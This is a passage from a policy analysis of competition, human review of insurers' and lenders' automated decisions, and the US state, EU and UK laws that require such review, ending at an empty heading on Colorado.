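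The $10 million went to the regulators, mostly to train examiners in reviewing claims software, and claimants received none of it. Romano and Hunter object that the ban on incentives did not cover the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. The agreement bound only Allstate and its affiliates, so if competition made insurers use Colossus this way, Allstate's rivals could keep doing so and undercut it.

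### Why the largest insurers refuse more

The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers had 32% of members in 2008 and 58% in 2023. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, published in June 2026, found that they refused more than smaller insurers. Large firms usually face less pressure from competitors, so if competition were the main cause of refusals, these three might be expected to refuse less. The table shows refusal rates for June 2024, as reported by Becker's and in the Medicare Rights Center's *Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care*.

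| Insurer | Long-term acute care hospital requests refused | Inpatient rehabilitation requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| CVS | 80% | 51% |
| Humana | 72% | 54% |
| UnitedHealth | 71% | 66% |
| The 16 others together | 42% | 41% |
| Lowest rate | 8% (UPMC) | 4% (Healthfirst) |

The rates come from about 3,200 requests for long-term hospitals and 19,400 for rehabilitation, according to Dehoff (2026), so the gap between the three largest insurers and the rest is too big to be due to chance. It could still reflect differences in patients or in the hospitals that made the requests. Part of the gap is also due to NaviHealth, a contractor for several insurers, which handled more than a third of these requests and refused 73% of those for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation.

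National market share is a poor measure of competition. People choose among the plans offered in their own county, where a large national insurer may have several strong rivals. If refusing care lets an insurer offer better benefits, the insurers that refuse most will attract members and grow. Large firms would then have high refusal rates because of competition. To check this, a researcher would need to know whether their refusal rates rose before or after they gained members.

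The wide spread in refusal rates is harder to reconcile with strong competitive pressure. If insurers had to refuse as much as their rivals to survive, UPMC and Healthfirst could hardly refuse so little. Some of the difference may be regional, and UPMC also runs hospitals, so it may keep part of what it spends on care. The inspector general also found that for-profit plans refused more than nonprofit ones, which fits the profit-seeking explanation better than the competitive one if the two kinds of plan have similar patients and locations.

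The three largest insurers' refusal rates also changed at different times. UnitedHealthcare's rate for nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to a letter that two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) sent the company. In a companion letter to Humana, the senators put its rate at 6.3% in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024. CVS's rate for all post-acute care stayed fairly stable from 2019 to 2022.

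Humana's increase came after UnitedHealthcare's, as it would have if Humana was following its rival. But both companies used the same contractor, naviHealth, whose practices could have affected them at different times. Comparing one month's figure with a full year's is also unreliable.

### Removing review without rivals

Public bodies have removed human review even though they faced no competition. In 2016, the Australian government automated its search for overpaid welfare benefits under a scheme known as Robodebt. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and, when it had no better information, divided that income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

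Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. The system would average his earnings over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight even for the fortnights when he earned nothing, and calculate that he had been overpaid. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for example by asking employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, the man had to produce the evidence himself or face a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as unfair and unlawful.

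Robodebt shows that an institution can remove review without competition, since the government's aim was to save public money, but not how much competition adds where it exists. Colossus began at a government insurer, which is weaker evidence because that insurer may have had rivals.

### Competition among lenders

Better software is a stronger explanation for reduced human review in lending, because the large US car lender's software outperformed its underwriters. But competition with rival lenders for loans caused part of that gap. A firm in that position may cut human review because competition distorts its reviewers' judgment, even if it isn't trying to save on their pay.

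Other lenders have kept or restored human review in competitive markets. After four years of competition, Fifth Third Bank still underwrote every car loan manually, while Ford's finance company still automated almost all of its decisions. The Chinese small-business lender brought loan officers back partly because competition was growing.

The studies of these lenders didn't measure how a bank changes its own reviews when a faster online lender arrives. A rival that approves loans in minutes puts pressure on the bank to make its reviews faster as well as less expensive. The bank could automate clear approvals and keep loan officers for close cases, or it could give officers less time for every file. Only the second response would reduce human review of the close cases, where a person is most useful.

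### Competing for members, and the 2025 pledges

Competition can also encourage insurers to review more generously, because patients and doctors dislike prior authorization. In 2022 and 2023, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers each dropped some requirements in response to complaints. UnitedHealthcare said its changes would remove nearly 20% of its prior authorizations. But according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, none of these changes reduced the requirements for post-acute care.

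Competition for members is likely to help least with care after a fall or stroke, because few people choose a plan with those events in mind. An insurer can please more members and lose less money by dropping approval requirements for common procedures that it seldom refuses.

In 2025, several insurers jointly pledged to improve prior authorization. They may have acted together because each feared being undercut if it acted alone, or because they wanted to head off regulation.

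The Better Medicare Alliance, an industry advocacy group quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OIG*, says insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across all kinds of health insurance, "including more than 15 percent in Medicare Advantage". It is unclear what the 15 percent is a share of. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million determinations in 2024, and 15 percent of those would be about 8 million, more than the 6.5 million reported for all markets. The percentage may cover only some insurers, or it may be Medicare Advantage's share of the 6.5 million.

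The two senators who wrote to Humana and UnitedHealthcare in July 2026 argued that little had changed. They relied on the inspector general's reports, which are good evidence that refusals were still common after the period the Senate staff had studied. But the figures in those reports are from June 2024, a year before the pledge, so they can't show whether insurers kept it.

KFF concludes that, without detailed data, it is hard to tell whether the pledge is making a meaningful difference. In 2026, 95% of Medicare Advantage members were still in plans that required prior authorization for nursing-facility stays. So the pledge hasn't removed the requirement for this kind of care, though insurers may be deciding requests faster or refusing fewer.

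### A study that could settle the question

The most useful study would follow insurers' reviews before and after a new rival enters some counties but not others. Suppose independent physicians reread a random sample of refusals, without knowing where or when they were made, and find that the share that were wrong rose from 13% to 19% in counties with a new rival and from 13% to 14% in similar counties without one. The estimated effect of competition would be the difference between the two increases, or 5 percentage points.

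To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the physicians would have to read about 1,570 refusals for each kind of county in each period, or nearly 6,300 altogether. They would have to read more if refusals from the same county tended to be similar. For comparison, the inspector general's 2022 study used 250 refused prior authorization requests.

With many counties and years, researchers could estimate:

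R(i,c,t) = β·N(c,t) + a(i,c) + b(i,t) + e(i,c,t)

R is a measure of review by insurer i in county c and year t, such as the median minutes per case, and N is the number of rivals in the county. The term a removes lasting differences between counties for the same insurer. The term b removes changes an insurer makes everywhere, such as buying new software, and e is random variation. β is negative if review gets shorter when rivals arrive.

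This method could miss a real effect if an insurer uses one national team of reviewers. When rivals enter Ohio, the insurer may shorten reviews in every state, and b would absorb the change. The researchers would then have to compare whole insurers according to how exposed each one was:

E(i,t) = Σ s(i,c)·N(c,t)

Here, s is the share of the insurer's members who lived in county c before any rivals entered. If insurer A had 60% of its members in counties that each gained one rival and insurer B had 10%, A's exposure would rise by 0.6 and B's by 0.1. If competition is the cause, A should cut review more than B, even for its members in counties that no rival had entered.

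Rivals don't choose counties at random. They may prefer places where the government pays more or where the older population is growing, and either could affect review directly. The researchers should account for local payment rates and check that, before rivals entered, review was changing at the same pace in the counties they chose as in the others. Mergers and national withdrawals would allow further tests, because an insurer that leaves the whole country isn't reacting to conditions in one county.

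Researchers could use the same study to test the other explanations if they collected enough information. Inserting known errors would show whether the reviewers or the software had improved. Caseloads would show whether staff were overloaded, and comparing for-profit and nonprofit insurers in the same county would help isolate the effect of the profit motive. Premiums, benefits and annual bids would show whether savings went to members. If review thinned and wrongful refusals rose equally at insurers with and without new rivals, competition would be an unlikely cause.

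Regulators don't yet have the data needed for this test. KFF reports that the federal Medicare agency began a pilot in 2026 to collect data on refusals by type of service and expects to require this data from 2027, but that the data won't be available for several years. The inspector general recommended that the agency also regularly collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it, but the agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. Researchers would also need insurers' computer logs to measure the human review itself.

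A similar study of banks could use the dates when an online lender began operating in different states. It would need each bank's records of which applications a loan officer examined, how long the officer spent on each, and what the software originally proposed. If the banks also approved a random sample of narrowly refused applicants before and after the online lender arrived, researchers could tell whether thinner review hurt applicants.

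## Writing a human review rule for insurance claims

Legislators have required human review without waiting for a study of competition. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven states passed laws on health insurers' use of AI in 2026, and that more than a dozen states have such rules in all. Most of these laws require a clinician to be involved when an insurer refuses care on medical grounds. They differ in which refusals they cover and what the clinician must do.

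The table compares six state laws with the federal rules for Medicare Advantage. California's text comes from AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The other state texts are the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026), the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*. Downcoding means paying a claim under a cheaper billing code than the one the doctor submitted.

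| Law | In force | Decisions covered | Who must act | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Refusals, delays and changes on medical grounds, before, during or after care | Licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the clinical history and the patient's circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 1, 2026 | Claims and prior authorizations refused on medical grounds | Medical director | Review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on any other source |
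| Iowa HF 2635 | July 1, 2026 (AI clause); January 1, 2027 (reviewer clause) | Prior authorization only | From 2027, a clinician in the same or a similar specialty as the requester | Make the decision and sign a statement of specific reasons |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | Adverse determinations | A qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer participating | Carry out a review before software issues the refusal |
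| Utah SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Prior authorization only | Someone who knows the condition, or consults a specialist who does | Use independent medical judgment (with an exception for consulting a specialist) and not rely solely on any other source |
| Illinois SB 3114 | January 1, 2028 | Downcoding only | Any person | Consider the information on the claim and follow coding guidelines |
| Medicare Advantage rules | In force; individual assessment since 2024 | Adverse decisions on medical grounds | Physician or other health professional with sufficient expertise | Review the decision before the insurer issues it, based on the patient's own circumstances |

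Iowa's law takes effect on July 1, 2026, but its section on who may refuse a request applies only to requests made from January 1, 2027. Until then, the law only bars insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request on medical grounds. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) and RISE both give the July date for the whole law.

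### Which decisions the rule covers

Most of these laws don't require human review of approvals, which keeps the cost down because insurers approve the great majority of requests. California's law is less clear, because one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, while another part of the same section implies that other staff can approve requests.

A rule that covers only outright denials would miss an insurer that shortens nursing-home stays. California covers such cases by including changes and delays, and Iowa by including any "downgrade" to a lower level of care. Arizona's new sections mention only denials.

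The grounds for refusal that a rule covers matter just as much. An insurer that refuses a claim because a document is missing can call the refusal administrative and avoid clinical review. Covering every administrative refusal would waste physicians' time on lapsed policies, so a drafter might include only those in which the missing document is clinical. In Arizona, by contrast, an amendment narrowed the rule to refusals based on medical necessity, removing those based on a treatment's experimental status or on other medical judgments, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*.

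Iowa's and Utah's review rules don't cover claims for care the patient has already received, such as those Cigna refused through PxDx. Leaving them out is defensible, since nobody misses treatment because of a late payment decision. But these claims are small and numerous, so insurers have the most reason to save reviewers' time on them.

### Who reviews, and when

Illinois lets any "natural person" make the first decision on downcoding, which is cheap and may be enough for checking a billing code. Iowa's specialty rule is the most demanding. If an orthopedic surgeon requests an operation, only a physician in the same or a similar field may refuse it. The insurer must also describe that physician's training to the surgeon and, if the surgeon asks for a conversation, arrange one within seven business days.

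Specialists are more likely to recognize an unusual case, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that less qualified clinicians may lose more accuracy when software is wrong. But specialists cost more, and a small insurer may struggle to find one for every field. Doctors signed the PxDx refusals, but a reviewer's qualifications don't help if the reviewer never opens the file.

The laws that cover refusals require the review before the insurer issues the decision. Illinois requires a person to make or review each downcoding decision but doesn't specify when, so an insurer might argue that a check after payment is enough. Reviewing later costs less and delays nobody. It may do little harm when a bill is in dispute, but a correction three weeks later is often useless to a patient waiting in hospital.

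### What the reviewer must read

California and the Medicare Advantage rules require insurers to base the decision on the patient's history and circumstances. Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 2026, bars insurers from using AI alone to downcode claims without a professional's review of the medical record (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). A reviewer who has the full record may find information that the codes leave out. But requiring the full record for a routine blood test would make the doctor's office send records that few reviewers need.

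The Illinois law splits the review between two people. The first need only consider the information on the claim. If the doctor disputes the result, a second person with experience providing that kind of care must read all the pertinent records the doctor sends. This saves money, but only claims that doctors dispute get the careful reading. A drafter could use the Illinois approach for small bills and require review of the full record from the start for hospital, nursing and rehabilitation care.

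### What software may do

The strictest option is to keep software out of refusals altogether. An earlier House version of Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned any use of AI to deny a claim on medical grounds, but the final law doesn't mention AI. A ban would protect reviewers from automation bias, but it would also deprive them of a tool that can find a relevant note in a long record.

Georgia lets software "participate in decision-making processes" as long as it does not supersede a clinical peer's judgment. An earlier draft, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, used a "sole basis" clause instead. RISE describes the final law as requiring a licensed provider's "review and approval", but the enacted text requires only that the peer participate.

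A rule that applies only to AI also lets insurers dispute what counts as AI. Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm, and a spokesperson said the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. Iowa's clause covers only an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm or system", so it might not cover a code list like the one in PxDx. California adds "other software tool", which is much harder to avoid. Arizona and Utah bar sole reliance on "any other source", so their rules apply whether the recommendation comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a nurse.

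### What the insurer records, and who can enforce

A rule that reviewers must read files is hard to enforce unless the insurer records who decided, when, and on what information. California requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. Utah requires insurers to publish figures on refusals and appeals and to report the median time between a request and a decision. That time measures how long the patient waited, so a request that sat in a queue for four days and got ten seconds of review would look the same as one that sat for four days and got an hour.

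Maryland and Washington require insurers to report on refusals that involved software, according to Silverboard and colleagues. Regulators could use these reports to decide where to look, though an insurer that defines AI narrowly will report fewer such refusals.

The state insurance or health regulator enforces most of these laws. California can impose a penalty for each failure, and Iowa can suspend an organization's authority to review requests if it breaks the rules repeatedly. Illinois's insurance department can enforce the procedure but can't decide whether a particular claim was downcoded correctly. That keeps the department out of thousands of billing disputes, but a doctor who loses one can't ask it to overrule the insurer.

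### Stricter bills in Florida and Louisiana

Florida considered a human review rule for most kinds of insurance, including car and home insurance, workers' compensation and health maintenance organizations. *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis, cites a survey in which 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers used or planned to use AI or machine learning.

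Under the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), a person with legal authority to deny the claim would have had to analyze the facts and the policy independently of any AI, check the accuracy of the software's output, and then decide. The insurer would have had to record that person's name, the date and time of the decision, and the basis for it. The times alone would immediately show if one doctor had refused fifty claims within ten seconds, even without a log of which files she opened.

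The bill was less clear about low payments, the usual complaint in car claims. It covered decisions to "reduce a claim payment", but if software such as Colossus suggested a low first offer, the insurer could say there was no earlier payment to reduce. FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) records that the House passed the bill on March 5, 2026. The Florida Senate's official bill history, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), shows that it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later.

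The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026) went further for health insurance. It would have required a licensed physician who had personally reviewed the medical record to sign each adverse determination. If AI had "materially contributed" to a determination, the law would have presumed it invalid unless the insurer showed that a clinician reached it independently, "without reliance upon algorithmic output". That would have moved the burden of proof to the insurer, which holds the records. It might also have led insurers to abandon useful software, because it is nearly impossible to prove that an output did not influence someone who saw it. The sponsor withdrew his support in the spring, and the Louisiana Legislature's *SB246* (2026) shows that the Senate withdrew the bill from its files on May 28.

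### Testing the laws on two processes

Suppose an insurer's software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on each request against a list and marks mismatches for refusal. A doctor then signs the refusals 50 at a time without opening a medical record, as former employees say Cigna's doctors did.

At another insurer, software forecasts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing facility. A clinician reads the whole file before ending coverage, but her manager scores her each month on how often her decisions match the forecast. Patients make similar allegations about nH Predict, and UnitedHealth denies them.

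The table assumes that both cases concern prior authorization on medical grounds, that the law applies to the insurer and that the reviewer has the required qualifications. The results are interpretations of the wording, and courts have not tested most of them.

| Law or bill | Doctor signs in batches | Clinician scored on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| California | Forbidden: she must consider the history and circumstances | Arguable: software may not "supplant" providers' decisions |
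| Arizona | Forbidden: she must review each refusal individually | Arguable: her judgment must be independent |
| Iowa in 2026 | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Iowa from 2027 | Arguable: she must make the decision and sign specific reasons | Probably allowed |
| Georgia | Arguable: the new section doesn't define participation | Probably allowed, unless the forecast replaces her stated judgment |
| Utah | Forbidden: she must use independent judgment | Arguable, as in Arizona |
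| Illinois | Not covered | Not covered |
| Medicare Advantage | Forbidden: the decision must rest on the patient's circumstances | Arguable: the forecast comes from other patients |
| Florida bill (died) | Forbidden if the code list counts as AI | Arguable: her analysis must be independent |
| Louisiana bill (withdrawn) | Forbidden: she must review the record | Presumed invalid if the forecast contributed materially |

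If the first insurer refused the claims after treatment, Iowa's and Utah's rules would not apply. If it instead paid them at a lower rate, the Illinois law would apply. That law requires a person to consider the information on each claim and bars insurers from downcoding "based solely on the reported diagnosis codes", either of which would forbid the practice.

Iowa's current clause may stop neither process because "sole basis" prohibits only complete reliance on AI. The first insurer can say that each refusal also rests on a coverage policy and a doctor's signature. If its doctor reverses three of 1,000 proposed refusals, it can cite those three as evidence that the software doesn't decide alone, although the software settled the other 997. The second insurer can defend itself even more easily because its clinician did read the file.

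A court could interpret such a clause more strictly, but the judge who let the state-law claim proceed in the Cigna case was applying a rule that allows only licensed professionals to issue refusals. Iowa's 2027 wording is closer to that rule, so it may prohibit batch signing too.

None of the six state laws clearly forbids a manager from scoring clinicians against a forecast. A drafter who wants to stop this needs a clause that bars insurers from paying, rating or disciplining reviewers or their supervisors by how often decisions match a software output. Allstate's 2010 agreement included a similar promise for the people who settled claims but left out many of their superiors. The clause would need an exception for audits, because insurers should be free to retrain reviewers who keep missing errors confirmed by independent experts.

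### How much review is enough

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he has seen require a person to sign off on the AI's proposals without specifying what that means. He added that people tend to become lazy over time and accept whatever the computer suggests. If he is right, such a law could add signatures without catching more mistakes.

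The objection is strong against Georgia's "participates" wording and Iowa's current clause. It is weaker against California's and Arizona's laws, which at least rule out signing a file unread but don't specify how closely the clinician must read it. The California Department of Insurance's official guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats who must decide and what software may not do, but sets no standard for how thorough a review must be.

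One reply is that courts and regulators can fill in the details, as they do with words such as "reasonable". That approach allows a two-minute review of a simple request and an hour-long review of a hard one. But an insurer can wait years to learn whether its process is lawful, and if it isn't, patients are harmed in the meantime.

A minimum review time would be easier to check, but it would waste effort on simple cases, and reviewers could meet it by leaving files open. A better rule would measure results by requiring insurers to insert known errors into reviewers' queues each year and report how many the reviewers catch. This testing would also cost money, and none of the laws in the table requires it. California requires insurers to check their software's accuracy periodically, but that check would not reveal a reviewer who approves everything the software proposes.

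### The insurers' objections

Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, argues that dealing with a patchwork of state and federal laws takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, the larger trade group, wants a single national approach. In Louisiana, a business association warned legislators that SB 246 would create "unnecessary compliance burdens" and put the state at a competitive disadvantage, BIZ Magazine reported.

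Nobody has a good estimate of what a human review rule would cost. Florida's legislative staff called the cost "indeterminate", and Arizona's budget analysts said they couldn't estimate it. The PxDx figures allow a rough calculation. If we assume a plausible rate of $150 an hour for a doctor's time, a five-minute review costs $12.50. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each nerve test it refused, so it could have paid for that review each time and kept more than 90% of the saving.

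But a full review by a nurse and a medical director can cost more than the test. An insurer that had to do one before every denial would pay small claims without question, and premiums would cover any unnecessary tests. Patients might still prefer that, but the added expense is a good reason to let the required depth of review depend on what is at stake.

The objection that human review causes delay is weaker, because insurers can still automate approvals and the law can set deadlines. California allows up to five business days for ordinary requests, and Utah allows up to seven calendar days. Both allow up to 72 hours for urgent requests. But a deadline can make reviews worse if requests rise and the insurer doesn't hire more reviewers.

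RISE replies that the differing state laws share much the same core: a clinician with final authority, attention to the individual patient, disclosure and continuing checks. A national insurer could adopt the strictest version of each everywhere. This would work for reading requirements, but less well for Iowa's specialty rule, because the expense grows with each additional state where an insurer voluntarily applies it.

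### Self-insured employer plans

A state review rule does not protect people in self-insured health plans, which only the federal government can regulate, as Schwarcz points out. Suppose a small firm buys coverage from an insurer, while a large manufacturer pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires the same insurer to process them. The state rule protects only the small firm's employees, even if the same doctor refuses claims from both groups. The Illinois law explicitly excludes self-insured plans.

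Another difference is that when the insurer wrongly refuses the second woman's claim, the manufacturer keeps the savings. The insurer still has a reason to refuse, because employers may choose an administrator partly on how low it keeps their costs. Competition could therefore reduce human review in these plans too, and a state can't set a minimum level of review that binds every administrator.

An insurer might apply the state standard to everyone because running two processes is inconvenient, but the state laws don't require it to. A reliable minimum would need a federal rule. The Labor Department's settlement with a claims administrator over bulk refusals shows that federal officials can act under existing law, though in that case they acted after the refusals had gone out.

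State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage either, so a better state law wouldn't help the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit, who depend on federal rules for protection. RISE reports that the federal Medicare agency declined to add AI safeguards for 2026 and left the matter to later rulemaking.

### Federal preemption of state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called excessive state regulation of AI. It directs the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws and ties some federal funding to compliance, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. The order doesn't by itself cancel any state law. Carmel Shachar, a health law scholar at Harvard, told KFF Health News that the power to override state law generally belongs to Congress, which had twice declined to bar states from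 regulating AI. She thought a legal challenge to the order would very likely succeed.

The threat to funding has still had an effect. Senator Jay Luneau said he shelved SB 246 because of the order and the possible loss of federal money, according to WRKF's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Six Louisiana legislators confirmed that they were dropping a total of seven AI bills. Georgia lawmakers sent their bill to the governor despite the same threat, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026), and it became law on May 5. Iowa, Utah and Illinois also passed their laws after the order.

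Congress could still decide how far states may regulate AI. A bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would override state AI laws only where they conflict with it and would let states adopt stronger protections, while the administration has sought something closer to an upper limit on state protections. Silverboard and colleagues wrote in late May that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare.

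A drafter can reduce the risk of federal preemption by regulating the review rather than the software. Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each refusal and use her own judgment, whatever produced the recommendation. A federal statute aimed at "AI laws" might not preempt it, and an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its code list isn't AI. Iowa's "sole basis" clause applies only to AI, so it would be much more likely to be preempted.

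## Applying European and US law to automated credit and insurance decisions

The state claims laws require a clinician to act before an insurer refuses to cover care, but few laws require anything similar before a lender refuses a loan. European law gives applicants a right to have a person involved when software decides alone. US federal law lets lenders automate every decision if they explain refusals and don't discriminate. A European bank whose staff merely sign off on the software's decisions may therefore break the law, while most US banks can lawfully abolish human review of loan applications.

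### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

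A firm may still decide by software alone if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. An online bank will probably rely on the contract exception, although a critic could reply that automation isn't necessary when the bank could hire loan officers. Whichever exception applies, the applicant must be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision, but nobody has to look at her application until she asks.

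The weak point in Article 22 is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk signs each refusal, the bank can argue that a person decided and that the article doesn't apply. Under guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, token involvement doesn't count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The SCHUFA ruling and nominal review

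SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman (OQ in the court's judgment) after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

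The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

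The ruling makes nominal review a much weaker defense. If a bank's clerks receive 1,000 applications with low scores and approve four, Article 22 still applies to the score even though the clerks signed every decision, because the score effectively determined the other 996. If they had approved 200, the score would probably have been one factor among several. The Court set no percentage, so cases in between are uncertain.

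This test can also apply to careful lenders, since attentive clerks with a very accurate score might approve only four applicants too. The ruling concerned a score from an outside agency, but a bank that builds its own model can explain it, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise in the same way. Another limitation is that a person at the credit agency can correct a score but can't grant the loan.

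### The right to an explanation, and a newer right to review

In February 2025, the Court decided how much an agency must explain (Case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A formula alone isn't enough, but an agency might explain how different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

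An explanation also makes human review more useful, because an applicant who knows which data counted against her can send the reviewer evidence about it.

The EU's new consumer credit directive, 2023/2225, avoids the problem with "solely" because its protections apply whenever a lender's credit assessment involves any automated processing, even if a clerk signs the decision. The consumer can then request an explanation, give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. EU countries had to apply the directive from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

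### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act deals with the quality of oversight more directly. It classifies systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The high-risk list doesn't include car and home insurance, and its insurance entry doesn't mention claims.

Article 14 applies mainly to developers, who must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires banks and insurers that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

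These articles don't require anyone to examine each application, and they don't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could probably comply by having a few trained analysts monitor a model that decides 10,000 applications a month, which is closer to auditing a sample than to approving each case. Telling overseers about automation bias may achieve little, since even the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial did worse when given flawed advice.

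The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU institutions reached a political agreement to delay them (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, says the new deadline for insurers is December 2027. Once the rules apply, a person who receives an adverse decision based on one of these systems can also ask the bank or insurer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

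### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, firms have generally been able to let software make significant decisions alone without meeting one of the old exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, so the change matters less for life and health insurance than for lending.

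The firm must still inform the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For an ordinary loan, these rights are much the same as those under Article 22, because EU lenders could often use the contract exception anyway. The Act also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful" human involvement, so a clerk's approval doesn't count if he signs without thinking. Ministers can make regulations on what is meaningful. The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK left the EU, so UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

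Sending cases to people can also create legal risks. Sargeant and colleagues examine a lender that hides the software's prediction from loan officers whenever the model is uncertain, so the officers decide those cases without it. Applicants from groups with little credit history would go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on which officer they got. They argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the lender applies the same uncertainty threshold to everyone. They consider the warning flags described earlier easier to justify legally.

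### Notices and discrimination rules in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the US refusal notice described earlier, and any reasons the lender gives must be specific. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a lender can't simply write that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

A lender using a complex model first has to work out the reasons for a refusal. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of default at 18% and the cut-off is 12%. The lender could replace one item in her file at a time with the typical value for people it narrowly approved. If changing her card balances lowers her estimated risk to 11%, but changing her length of employment lowers it only to 16%, the card balances are the main reason. This method can mislead when several items interact, because changing any one of them may make little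 difference.

No US federal law gives credit applicants a general right to human review. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 mainly addresses inaccurate and secret files. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 addresses discrimination, and was passed when lenders often refused married women credit in their own names. People made much of that discrimination possible through their own decisions, so a right to see another loan officer would not have been an obvious solution. The regulation implementing the 1974 Act expressly permits statistically sound scoring systems. An applicant can dispute an error with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate, but the lender doesn't have to reopen the application if the bureau corrects the error.

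Deliberate discrimination is illegal everywhere, but federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact, another way of proving discrimination. Under this approach, a lender can be liable if a neutral rule disproportionately excludes a protected group and the lender lacks a sufficient business reason for it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcement based on disparate impact, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing it from the credit regulation. An examiner therefore needs the version of the regulation in force on the date of the refusal. For mortgages, a 2015 Supreme Court decision allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states allow them under their own laws.

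Where disparate impact doesn't apply, lenders have less legal reason to pay people to compare the software's refusals across groups. Guidance on managing models provides another check but gives applicants no rights. According to Monitaur, the current federal guidance for banks, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. That exclusion shouldn't affect an ordinary model that predicts default, since it is neither.

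### Colorado's right to human review

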